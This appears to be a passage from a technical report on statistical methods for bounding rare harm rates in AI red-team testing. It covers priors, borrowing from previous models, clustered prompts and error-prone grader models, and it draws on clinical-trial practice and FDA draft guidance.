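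The expected number of incidents is m times the posterior mean. With the uniform prior this is 1,000,000 × 1/1,002, or 998. With the Jeffreys prior it is 1,000,000 × 0.5/1,001, or about 500. Both distributions are very skewed. Under the Jeffreys prior the median is only about 230, and a small chance of thousands of incidents raises the expected number.

For the uniform prior, the probability of no incident is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is 1,001/1,001,001, or 0.1%. For the Jeffreys prior, it is approximately √(n/(n + m)), or 3.2%. Switching between these two standard priors therefore changes the probability of no incident by a factor of about 32, while the upper bound changes by a factor of 1.6 and the expected count by a factor of 2.

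A test of 1,000 outputs barely distinguishes between very low harm rates. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 99.0% chance of producing no harmful output in the test, and at 1 in a million the chance is 99.9%. At such low rates, the posterior therefore has nearly the same shape as the prior. Yet a deployment of a million uses is only likely to be free of harm if the rate is well below 1 in a million. The uniform prior gives rates below 1 in a million a probability of 0.0001%, which a clean test raises to about 0.1%. The Jeffreys prior gives them about 0.064%, which the same test raises to about 3.6%.

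The upper bound depends much less on the prior because the data are informative about harm rates in that range. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful output in the test, and at 3 in 1,000 the chance falls to 5%.

Even the upper bound is stable only across a limited range of priors. Winkler and colleagues found that varying a in a Beta(a, a) prior for the contrast agent could bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. In the AI example, a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives a bound of about 0.06%, an expected count of 100 incidents and a 50% chance of no incidents. Few people would choose that prior as a default, but the 1,000 tests don't rule it out. The probability of no incidents that a developer quotes after a clean test therefore depends mostly on its prior, and the developer should show how the figure changes under other priors.

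Forecasts covering fewer uses depend less on the choice of prior. After 1,000 clean tests, the uniform prior gives even odds that the next 1,000 uses will be clean, while the Jeffreys prior gives the same odds for the next 3,000. For the next 50 uses, the probability of no incident is above 95% under both priors.

### When a cautious bound misleads

Reporting an upper bound on an error rate can make a related risk look too small, although people often choose the bound because it seems cautious. In a case Winkler and colleagues describe, a newborn named Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder, which affects 1 baby in 250,000, depended on the test's false-positive rate. If that rate was zero, as observed, she certainly had the disorder. If it was 3 in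 13,000, the upper bound given by the rule of three, her chance was below 2%. Using the mean of a posterior for the rate that also drew on medical experts' advice, her chance was about 5%.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with an automated monitor that has never raised a false alarm. Using a high upper bound for the false-alarm rate avoids overrating the monitor, but it also makes each new alarm look like weaker evidence of a real problem.

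*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three estimates makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. Suppose a developer tests for ten unrelated harms, each on its own sample of 1,000 uses, and finds none. The ten upper bounds, 0.3% each, add up to 3%. But with uniform priors, the 95% upper bound on the sum of the ten rates is only about 1.6%, because the rates are very unlikely to all be near their limits at once. Readers can calculate this from the ten posteriors, but with only the ten bounds they must either add them or make further assumptions.

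### Three harmful outputs instead of none

If the grader instead finds 3 harmful outputs in the 1,000, the Wald interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64%. It no longer has zero width, but it includes negative harm rates, which are impossible. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. The table gives the Bayesian results for both cases.

| | 0 harmful, uniform prior | 0 harmful, Jeffreys prior | 3 harmful, uniform prior | 3 harmful, Jeffreys prior |
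|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(1, 1,001) | Beta(0.5, 1,000.5) | Beta(4, 998) | Beta(3.5, 997.5) |
| 95% upper bound on the harm rate | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.77% | 0.70% |
| Expected incidents in 1,000,000 uses | 998 | 500 | 3,992 | 3,497 |
| 95% predictive interval for incidents | 25 to 3,680 | 0 to 2,510 | 1,090 to 8,730 | 850 to 7,980 |
| Probability of no incident | 0.1% | 3.2% | 1 in a trillion | 3 in 100 billion |

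With three events, the two priors give upper bounds within about 10% of each other and expected counts within about 15%. The probabilities of a clean deployment still differ about thirtyfold, but both are too small for the difference to matter in practice. The forecast is also much more precise in relative terms. Under the uniform prior, the upper end of the predictive interval is 8 times the lower end, compared with almost 150 times after a clean test.

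Kaur measures how much one harmful output should change someone's mind. If the harm rate is either 1 in 100,000 or half that, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by only about 0.3%, while a single harmful output in the same run nearly doubles them. For common harms, the clean run is the stronger evidence. If the rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, 520 clean prompts favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One harmful output also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because the higher rate would typically produce about five.

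### The cost of a small bound

Since the bound is about 3/n, making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many clean tests. A bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. Grading that many outputs by hand at one a minute would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time grader. A run of 1.3 million clean tests, equal to the number of conversations OpenAI analysed, would give a bound of 2.3 per million.

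A safe model can also fail such a test. If the true rate is 1 in a million, all 3 million outputs will be clean only 5% of the time. A model with a tenth of that rate would still produce at least one harmful output in about a quarter of such tests. To reach the same bound, the developer would have needed to test about 4.7 million outputs if one was harmful, and about 7.8 million if three were. The developer also has to fix the test size in advance, because extending a test until the bound looks good enough invalidates the 95% confidence level.

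These figures use the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, and a Bayesian analysis can need more or fewer tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares beta priors with deliberately pessimistic ones for software that has already failed a few times. The pessimistic priors required roughly ten times as many further runs to support the same claim.

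A claim about the whole deployment requires even more tests. For a 95% probability of no incident in a million uses, the developer would need about 19 million clean tests with the uniform prior, or 9 million with the Jeffreys prior. Direct testing on this scale is rarely practical, so researchers look for methods to estimate rates too low to observe.

### What the calculation assumes

All these results assume that the tests are independent, that the grader labels every output correctly, and that the developer drew the tests from the population of uses it wants to make a claim about.

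Outputs with a common cause are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 outputs came from 100 prompts, each sampled ten times. If the ten outputs from a prompt always agreed, the test would contain only 100 independent results, and the upper bound would be 3% instead of 0.3%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, similarly bases its safety claim on the smaller of two counts. Its evaluator made no false detections on 20 components, so the upper limit on the false-detection rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set beforehand. Counting the components separately under each test condition gave 0 in 54 and a limit of 5.4%, which the paper treats as descriptive.

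Doubt about whether tests are independent can matter more as failure-free tests accumulate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers an assessor who thinks the tests might be positively correlated and otherwise makes conservative assumptions. The assessor's confidence in the software can eventually fall towards zero as the run of failure-free tests grows longer, because a very long run is also what one would expect if each test largely repeated the one before.

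Labelling errors can distort the result in either direction. If the grader misses half of all harmful outputs, finding none limits only the rate of harm the grader can detect, so the bound on the true rate doubles to 0.6%. If the grader wrongly flags 3 in every 1,000 harmless outputs, a model that produces no harmful outputs will typically appear to have produced about three.

The third assumption is that the developer tested every kind of future use. If 1% of future uses are of a kind that the test left out, the test places no limit on the harm rate within that 1%. The overall harm rate could then be as high as about 1.3%, even though the bound for the tested uses is 0.3%. More tests of the same kind would not reduce the extra 1%.

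The tests must also match how harm would occur. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has to pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it just before each milestone ten times, and it fails all forty attempts. The testers want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The forty results support that claim for at least 169 attempts in deployment if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

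## Where may the prior come from, and how much may it count?

A developer can usually find a better prior than the standard weak ones, because it knows how often the previous version of the model caused the same harm. Drug researchers have combined old trials with new ones since the 1970s, and much of that work is about how far to trust the old results.

### Borrowing from earlier trials

One trial of secukinumab, an antibody drug for a chronic inflammatory disease called ankylosing spondylitis, gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only six. Six patients are too few to estimate well how often people improve on placebo, but eight earlier trials had measured this. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists 513 placebo patients from those trials, of whom 127 (about 25%) improved.

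The researchers could not simply add the 513 patients to their six. The rate of improvement ranged from 12% in one earlier trial to 37% in another, a wider spread than chance would usually produce, so the new trial might have an unusual placebo rate too. The meta-analytic-predictive method allows for this by partial pooling. It gives each trial its own true rate, usually on the log-odds scale, and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution:

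θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the average across trials and τ measures how much the trials differ. The eight old trials provide estimates of both, with some uncertainty. The method then predicts θ for a ninth trial and uses this predictive distribution as the prior for the new study.

For the secukinumab trial, the result was approximately a Beta(11, 32) prior, with a mean of 26%. A prior's effective sample size is the number of observations that would carry the same information. For a Beta(a, b) prior, it is normally a + b, which here is 43. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) explain in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* that the effective sample size has to be smaller than the number of historical patients because trials differ. Here, 513 historical patients counted for about as much as 43 new ones.

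A prior worth 43 patients still has seven times the weight of data from six patients. Thall shows what can go wrong when such a prior comes from optimism instead of data. An investigator who is confident that a treatment works in 80% of patients might choose a Beta(80, 20) prior, which is worth 100 patients. If none of the trial's 20 patients responds, the posterior mean response rate is still 67%.

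### One previous model

An AI developer may have only one close predecessor to borrow from. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, work through the same situation in medicine. If the old study's estimate has standard error s₁, the variance of the prior for the new study is

s₁² + 2E[τ²]

The first term is the sampling error of the old estimate. The second reflects how much the two studies are expected to differ, and it has a factor of 2 because both true values vary around the common average. One study contains no information about τ, so the researcher has to assume a value.

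One example is a trial of the drug ramipril in children with Alport syndrome, a rare disease. The trial enrolled 20 patients, and the researchers also had observational data on 70. With a moderate assumption about τ, the 70 patients had an effective sample size of about 26. With the same data, halving the assumed scale of τ raises that to 46, and doubling it lowers it to 13.

For a language model, we can do the equivalent calculation on a log scale. Suppose the old model gave 20 harmful outputs in 200,000 representative uses, a rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error of the log rate is about 1/√20, or 0.22. Suppose also that the rate typically doubles or halves from one release to the next, so the standard deviation of the change in the log rate is ln 2, or 0.69. The combined standard deviation is √(0.22² + 0.69²) = 0.73, which gives a 95% range for the new model's rate of about 0.24 to 4.2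 in 10,000. The 200,000 old uses then give about as much information about the new model's rate as 19,000 uses of the new model would.

Running the old model ten million times would barely narrow the range, which would still be about 0.26 to 3.9 in 10,000, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is about how much the new model differs from the old one. If rates typically changed by a factor of ten between releases, the range would stretch from about 1 in a million to nearly 1 in 100, and the old record would be almost useless as a prior.

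A developer can estimate the typical change between releases by comparing several earlier pairs. Drug researchers can't treat the patients from an old trial again under a current protocol, but a developer can usually rerun its old models on the same prompts and have the same grader label the outputs.

### When the prior supplies the answer

Suppose a developer starts from a uniform prior and tests 9,998 outputs from the previous model, all of them harmless. The posterior is Beta(1, 9,999). The developer uses this as the prior for the new model, without discounting it, and tests 1,000 of the new model's outputs, which are also all harmless. The new posterior is Beta(1, 10,999), and its 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.027%.

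Nearly all the reassurance in that result comes from the old model. The prior already had a bound of 0.030% before anyone tested the new model, while the 1,000 tests on their own give a bound of 0.30%. Adding the tests to the prior lowers the expected number of incidents in a million uses only from 100 to 91.

Now suppose new training has introduced a failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 uses. The test of 1,000 outputs will miss it 37% of the time, and the developer will then publish a bound of 0.027% for a model whose true harm rate is almost four times as high. Even if the test finds three harmful outputs, the bound is still only 0.070%, less than a quarter of the rate seen in the test. The bound rises above the true 0.1% only if at least six of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, which happens in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests.

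A reader could see from the effective sample size that this prior outweighs the new test, provided that the developer uses a suitable formula. The usual formula, a + b, gives 10,000 outputs, ten times the size of the new test. The measure that Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues recommend for more complicated priors, which Röver and Friede also use, gives 1 for any Beta(1, b) prior on the rate with b above 1. It would still give 1 after the new tests, or after a million more clean ones, so a + b is much more informative for clean records.

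There is still a good case for borrowing from the previous version's record. A new version often shares much of its predecessor's data, safety training and filters, so many harm rates may change little between releases. For those harms, the old rate is a far better guess than a uniform prior. OpenAI uses the previous model's rate as a baseline for judging its own forecasts. Ignoring the old record would also waste tests the developer has already run.

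Continuity between versions is least certain for the failures that matter most in a new release. A change in training can create a behaviour that no earlier version showed, and thousands of clean tests on those versions contain no information about it. Borrowing from earlier results makes most sense for a harm the developer has measured across several releases, under training changes similar to the latest one. If the developer has added a new tool or training method that could plausibly cause the harm, it should rely much more on the new tests.

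### Discounting the old record

The simplest discount, which statisticians call a power prior, counts each old observation as a fraction of a new one. If each of the 9,998 old tests counts as a tenth of a new test, the prior carries about as much weight as the 1,000 new tests, and the upper bound after a clean result is 0.15%. The discount does not depend on the results of the new tests.

A robust mixture prior adjusts the discount to the new data. It combines the historical prior with a weak one:

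prior = (1 − w) × historical prior + w × weak prior

Weber and colleagues interpret w as the probability that the old information is irrelevant to the new study. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the two parts as competing models, one for using the historical data and one for ignoring it. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards whichever part gave the observed data the higher probability.

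Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023), in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights*, apply this to the secukinumab trial, with a weight of 75% on Beta(11, 32) and 25% on a uniform prior. In the real trial, one of the six placebo patients improved, which fits the historical rate and would raise the historical part's weight to 88%. They also imagine that four of the six had improved. The historical prior gives that result a probability of 4.3% and the uniform prior 14.3%, so the historical weight falls:

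(0.75 × 0.043) / (0.75 × 0.043 + 0.25 × 0.143) ≈ 0.475

The estimated placebo rate is then 47%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 87%. Without the weak part, the estimate would have been 31%, with an interval from 19% to 44%, even though two-thirds of the new patients had improved.

For rare harms, the choice of the mixture's weak part matters a great deal. The next table applies four priors to the new model. Each mixture starts with equal weight on the old record, Beta(1, 9,999), and on a weak part, which is either the uniform prior or Beta(1, 99). Under Beta(1, 99), a new failure would affect 1% of uses on average.

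| Prior | 0 harmful in 1,000: weight on old record | 0 harmful: 95% upper bound | 3 harmful in 1,000: weight on old record | 3 harmful: 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record only | 100% | 0.027% | 100% | 0.070% |
| Old record and uniform | 99.9% | 0.027% | 41% | 0.69% |
| Old record and Beta(1, 99) | 91% | 0.057% | 1% | 0.70% |
| Uniform only | 0% | 0.30% | 0% | 0.77% |

With the uniform alternative, a developer could say that it gave a 50% chance to the old record being irrelevant, and still publish the same bound after a clean test that it would have published if it had never doubted the record. Under the uniform prior, about 500 harmful outputs would be expected in the test, so a clean result reduces that prior's weight almost to zero. Beta(1, 99) is a more credible alternative because it describes the kind of failure that new training might plausibly introduce. When three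 harmful outputs appear, it receives almost all of the posterior weight.

Even this better mixture gives a bound of 0.057% after a clean test, which is too low if the true rate is 0.1%. Mixtures protect against conflicts that show up in the data, but a rare new failure often doesn't show up in a test. The developer therefore has to justify w and the alternative before the test, for instance from the share of past releases in which some harm rate jumped and the size of those jumps.

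### What the FDA asks drug companies to justify

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs may be sold in the United States, has set out what it wants to see when a company borrows old data. Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) was published as draft guidance in January. It was still a draft when the agency scheduled a webinar on it for 14 October, according to CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance*. The draft is labelled "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would not bind companies. In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation.

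Within those limits, the draft asks the company to specify the prior in the trial protocol and give "strong justification" for borrowing, including why a trial without borrowing isn't feasible. The company should review all relevant evidence, both supporting and contrary, describe each source it used or excluded, and show that it did not choose studies for their favourable results. Earlier data are more relevant if they are recent and if the patients, the outcome and the way of measuring it match those of the new trial.

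The FDA also wants sponsors to simulate how the planned analysis would perform if the prior is wrong, using a broad range of true treatment effects that includes no effect in the new population. After the trial, sponsors should report how far the prior and the data disagreed and show the results under priors that borrow more or less. The draft recommends reporting the effective sample size across the whole plausible range of outcomes and suggests comparing it with the size of the new trial.

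One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the 1,000 clean tests. If a drug has already succeeded in adults, a prior built from the adult trials without any discount could meet the usual standard for success before any child enrols. The adult data would often outweigh the children's results. The agency accepts borrowing from adult data, but often prefers a prior centred near the adult result with much more uncertainty around it. It has also accepted borrowing between trials of the same drug. The main analysis of the phase 3 trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, formally included phase 2 data, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

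Drug companies welcomed the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods but objected to the amount of work it would require. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the trade group PhRMA wanted lighter requirements for noninformative priors because they contain fewer assumptions to check. Lighter requirements are reasonable when the data will outweigh the prior, but they would be a poor rule for rare AI harms because, according to the FDA's draft, noninformative priors can have a large effect when the data contain little information about the quantity of interest.

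AI developers could adopt most of these requirements fairly easily. A developer would fix the prior before testing, name the old model and explain that choice. It would then simulate new failures at several rates, as in the example of 1 in 1,000, and report how often its published bound would miss the true rate. It should also show the bounds with and without borrowing side by side, so readers can see how much the new tests contributed. It is harder to decide who should choose the prior for a public report.

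### Stating only a few beliefs

Even an honest developer may be unable to justify a full prior. It might have good reason to be 95% sure that the harm rate is at most 0.03%, but a Beta(1, 9,999) prior also assigns a probability to every other range of rates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a system has failed rarely or never, these extra assumptions can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning".

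Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and other researchers in software reliability developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid them. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from a given unsafe state is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method reports the worst result that any of them would produce after the tests.

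In the simplest case, one can find the worst prior by hand. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the harm rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value b. To make the claim look as weak as possible after n clean tests, put the whole probability θ exactly at ε, since a clean run is less likely there than at any lower rate. Put the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be. The posterior probability of the claim is then at least

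θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table gives the approximate number of clean tests needed to support three claims at the 99% level, based on the belief above with θ = 95% and ε = 0.03%. The last column uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.

| Claim about the harm rate | Full Beta(1, 9,999) prior | Only the belief "95% sure it is at most 0.03%" | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.10% | 0 | 2,360 | 4,600 |
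| At most 0.05% | 0 | 8,250 | 9,210 |
| At most 0.03% | 5,350 | No number is enough | 15,350 |

The full prior supports the first two claims before any tests on the new model. Those claims follow from the shape of the beta distribution, and an assessor who can't defend that shape needs thousands of clean tests to make them. For the 0.05% claim, the partial belief reduces the number of tests needed by only about a tenth compared with having no prior.

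In the bottom row, adding a belief seems, paradoxically, to make the claim impossible. If that belief is all we state, 5% of the probability could lie just above 0.03%, and no number of clean tests can distinguish a rate of 0.03% from a slightly higher one. The Clopper-Pearson method can reach 99% because its confidence level is not the probability that this model's rate is below 0.03%.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues that assessors don't have to believe in the worst prior, which puts all its probability at two points. It matters because it is consistent, at least as a limiting case, with everything they were willing to state. If they find it absurd, they can state and defend another belief that excludes it. As they add beliefs, the results approach those of an ordinary Bayesian analysis, according to *Conservative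 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

The worst prior also depends on the question. After 1,000 clean tests, the partial belief allows up to 319 expected incidents in a million uses, compared with 91 under the full beta prior. The prior that gives 319 puts its remaining 5% of probability near an incident rate of 0.13%. An assessor who instead reused the prior that is worst for the 0.05% claim would get 308, which is slightly too low. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that errors of this kind are always optimistic, so a developer that publishes several figures needs a separate worst case for each.

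Conservative inference removes unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but the stated belief can still be wrong. If that belief comes from the previous model's clean record, a new failure undermines it just as it would the beta prior. An assessor who allows for this by being 90% sure instead of 95% needs about 3,420 clean tests to support the 0.10% claim, up from 2,360.

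## Which features of red-team data make a simple interval wrong?

The intervals in the previous two sections assume that the outputs are independent, that every label is correct, and that the tester's results did not affect when the test ended or what came next. Red-team data often violate all of these assumptions, and a better prior does not fix the resulting errors.

### Repeated tries at the same prompt

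Red-teamers usually sample one prompt several times or reword it slightly, and outputs from the same prompt tend to agree. If a prompt's elicitation probability is close to zero, ten tries will almost certainly give ten harmless outputs, and the last nine add little information about other prompts.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt. If h is the average elicitation probability, then

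ρ = (variance of the elicitation probabilities across prompts) / [h(1 − h)]

It is 0 if all prompts are equally likely to produce harm, and 1 if each prompt either always or never does. When testers try each prompt k times, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent tests by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests. With 100 prompts, ten tries each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 outputs count as about 182 independent tests. If all 1,000 are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 1.6% instead of 0.3%.

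The design effect gives an approximate bound, because prompts can vary in many ways that give the same ρ. If the elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution, the exact bound is about 1.0%. The bound is highest, at 1.5%, when about 3% of prompts cause harm half the time and the rest never do. The design effect is therefore slightly too cautious here, which is acceptable for a safety claim.

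A test with no harmful outputs can't be used to estimate ρ, because a thousand harmless outputs look the same whether or not some prompts are riskier than others. The developer has to estimate ρ from other data, such as results for an older model or for a similar but more common harm. Without such data, the developer can assume that ρ is 1 and count prompts instead of outputs, which raises the bound to 3%.

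Extra tries per prompt soon add little information. With a ρ of 0.5, a million tries at each of the 100 prompts would give about as much information as 200 independent tests, while a single try at each of 1,000 unrelated prompts would give as much as 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data, where going beyond about 20 to 50 samples per prompt reduced uncertainty only slightly. Its suggestion that testers could stop sampling once the estimates settle is risky for rare harms, because a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of giving 50 harmless outputs in a row, and its estimate will then look settled at zero.

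Attempts can also share a topic or an attacker, and large clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation is weak. If ten red-teamers make 100 attempts each and ρ within one person's attempts is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so their 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 168 independent attempts.

### Modelling the clusters

One value of ρ is too crude when outputs cluster within prompts, prompts within topics, and topics within larger domains. A hierarchical model estimates the variation at each level together, using the partial pooling that appeared earlier with glioma diagnoses and drug trials. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a simplified form, their model for domain *j* is

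correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ),  log[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] = dⱼ,  dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

where nⱼ is the number of questions, pⱼ is the chance of a correct answer, and σ measures how much domains differ. The equations work equally well with harmful outputs in place of correct answers.

Luettgau and colleagues applied the hierarchical model to answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude scored 47% on coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores, and its interval is wide enough to include both.

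That wide interval better reflects the uncertainty about how a third domain might turn out. But a harm forecast should weight each domain by how often users bring it up, rather than use either average.

The priors also need care. Luettgau and colleagues describe theirs as mildly informative, but their prior for σ puts most of its weight on values below 0.1. Under that prior, a domain's odds of a correct answer would typically be within 10% of the average. The actual odds in the two domains differed by a factor of about six. Thousands of questions per domain were enough to override the prior, but a few clean tests per harm category would not be.

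Suppose a developer runs 100 independent tests on each of ten topics and finds five harmful outputs, all in one topic. Analysed separately, each clean topic has an upper bound of 3%. If the developer instead gives every topic a Beta(0.5, 99.5) prior, which is centred on the overall rate of 0.5% and counts as much as 100 tests, the bound for each clean topic falls to about 1%, and the estimate for the bad topic falls from 5% to 2.75%. These figures would be reasonable if the topics were alike, but with all five harmful outputs in one topic, they probably aren't. A full hierarchical model would estimate how much the topics differ and pool less. If all ten topics were clean, the data would show no differences between them, and the amount of pooling would depend on the model's prior.

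HiBayES also includes an example of extreme clustering, from GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on it with ten repeats per task and various levels of reasoning effort, which gave 11,650 results. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so for a claim about tasks in general, the number of independent observations is much closer to 165 than to 11,650. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary from task to task, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial one.

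### The test set or the wider population?

Whether clustering matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

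For rare harms, the harm rate on the tested prompts can be very different from the rate in the population they came from. If a developer tries each of 100 prompts 10,000 times and sees no harm, the average harm rate on those prompts is at most about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. The bound for the population could still be 3%, because up to 3% of possible prompts might cause harm every time even though the test included none of them.

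Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). The usual method averages the scores and calculates a standard error by dividing the standard deviation across questions by √n. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, this gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) but valid for generalized accuracy (across the wider population of questions). A hierarchical model similar to those in HiBayES gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

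The hierarchical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which helps a tester decide how to divide the next thousand outputs between new questions and repeats of old ones. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about spotting logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, results on the table task varied more between questions and less between tries at the same question. New questions would therefore add more information than repeats on the table task.

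The two measures of accuracy suit different decisions. A fixed set of prompts is a good way to check whether a new model is worse than the old one, but a deployment forecast needs an estimate for the wider population of prompts. Even generalized accuracy covers only prompts similar to those in the test, and users may send different ones.

### Graders that make mistakes

People cannot read a million outputs, so developers use grader models to label them. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million outputs, the grader would typically flag about 90 of the 100 harmful ones, along with about 1,000 harmless ones.

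| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The measured rate is 10.9 in 10,000, about eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged outputs are actually harmful. A simple 95% interval runs from 10.3 to 11.5 in 10,000, so it excludes the true rate. Testing more outputs would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true rate.

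Published error rates for graders are much higher than the 0.1% in this example. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared GPT-5's labels with human ones on 1,250 responses in four harm categories, for a total of 5,000 decisions. In 146 of these, people judged the response harmful. GPT-5 missed 76 of those and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 93.4%, but a grader that labeled everything safe would have scored 97.1%. Nearly half of the errors involved educational or explanatory text.

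Those figures imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless responses. If that rate held for traffic with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The false-positive rate might well be lower in ordinary traffic, since annotators wrote most of the prompts to cover harmful subjects. But *AICompanionBench* (2026), which covers conversations with AI companions, also reports high false-positive rates, ranging from 3% to 90% across 20 model graders.

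If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the flags. Write TPR for the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags and FPR for the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The expected flag rate is

flag rate = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h)

and solving for the harm rate h gives

h = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 article on estimating how common a disease is from a screening test. In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899 recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

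### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

In practice the developer has to estimate both error rates from outputs that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty. For n graded outputs, m₀ human-labelled harmless outputs and m₁ human-labelled harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

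[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + h² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where f is the flag rate. In their simulations of a weak grader, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, while the coverage of the corrected one stayed close to 95%. Those simulations used rates in steps of five percentage points, so they say little about rates near 1 in 10,000.

At such low rates, the middle term is much larger than the others. If the developer knew the error rates exactly, the million outputs in the example would give a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.7 in 10,000. Suppose it instead estimated the false-positive rate from 10,000 harmless outputs, ten of which the grader flagged, and the detection rate from 100 harmful ones. The interval would then run from zero to about 8 in 10,000. To make the middle term as small as the first, people would have to label more than 900,000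 harmless outputs, so the automated grader would save them almost no work.

The developer would do better to ignore the grader and have people label 10,000 randomly chosen outputs. If they found one harmful output, as they would on average, the exact 95% interval would be about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when correcting a grader works better than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. For rare harms, the grader's false-positive rate must be lower than the harm rate.

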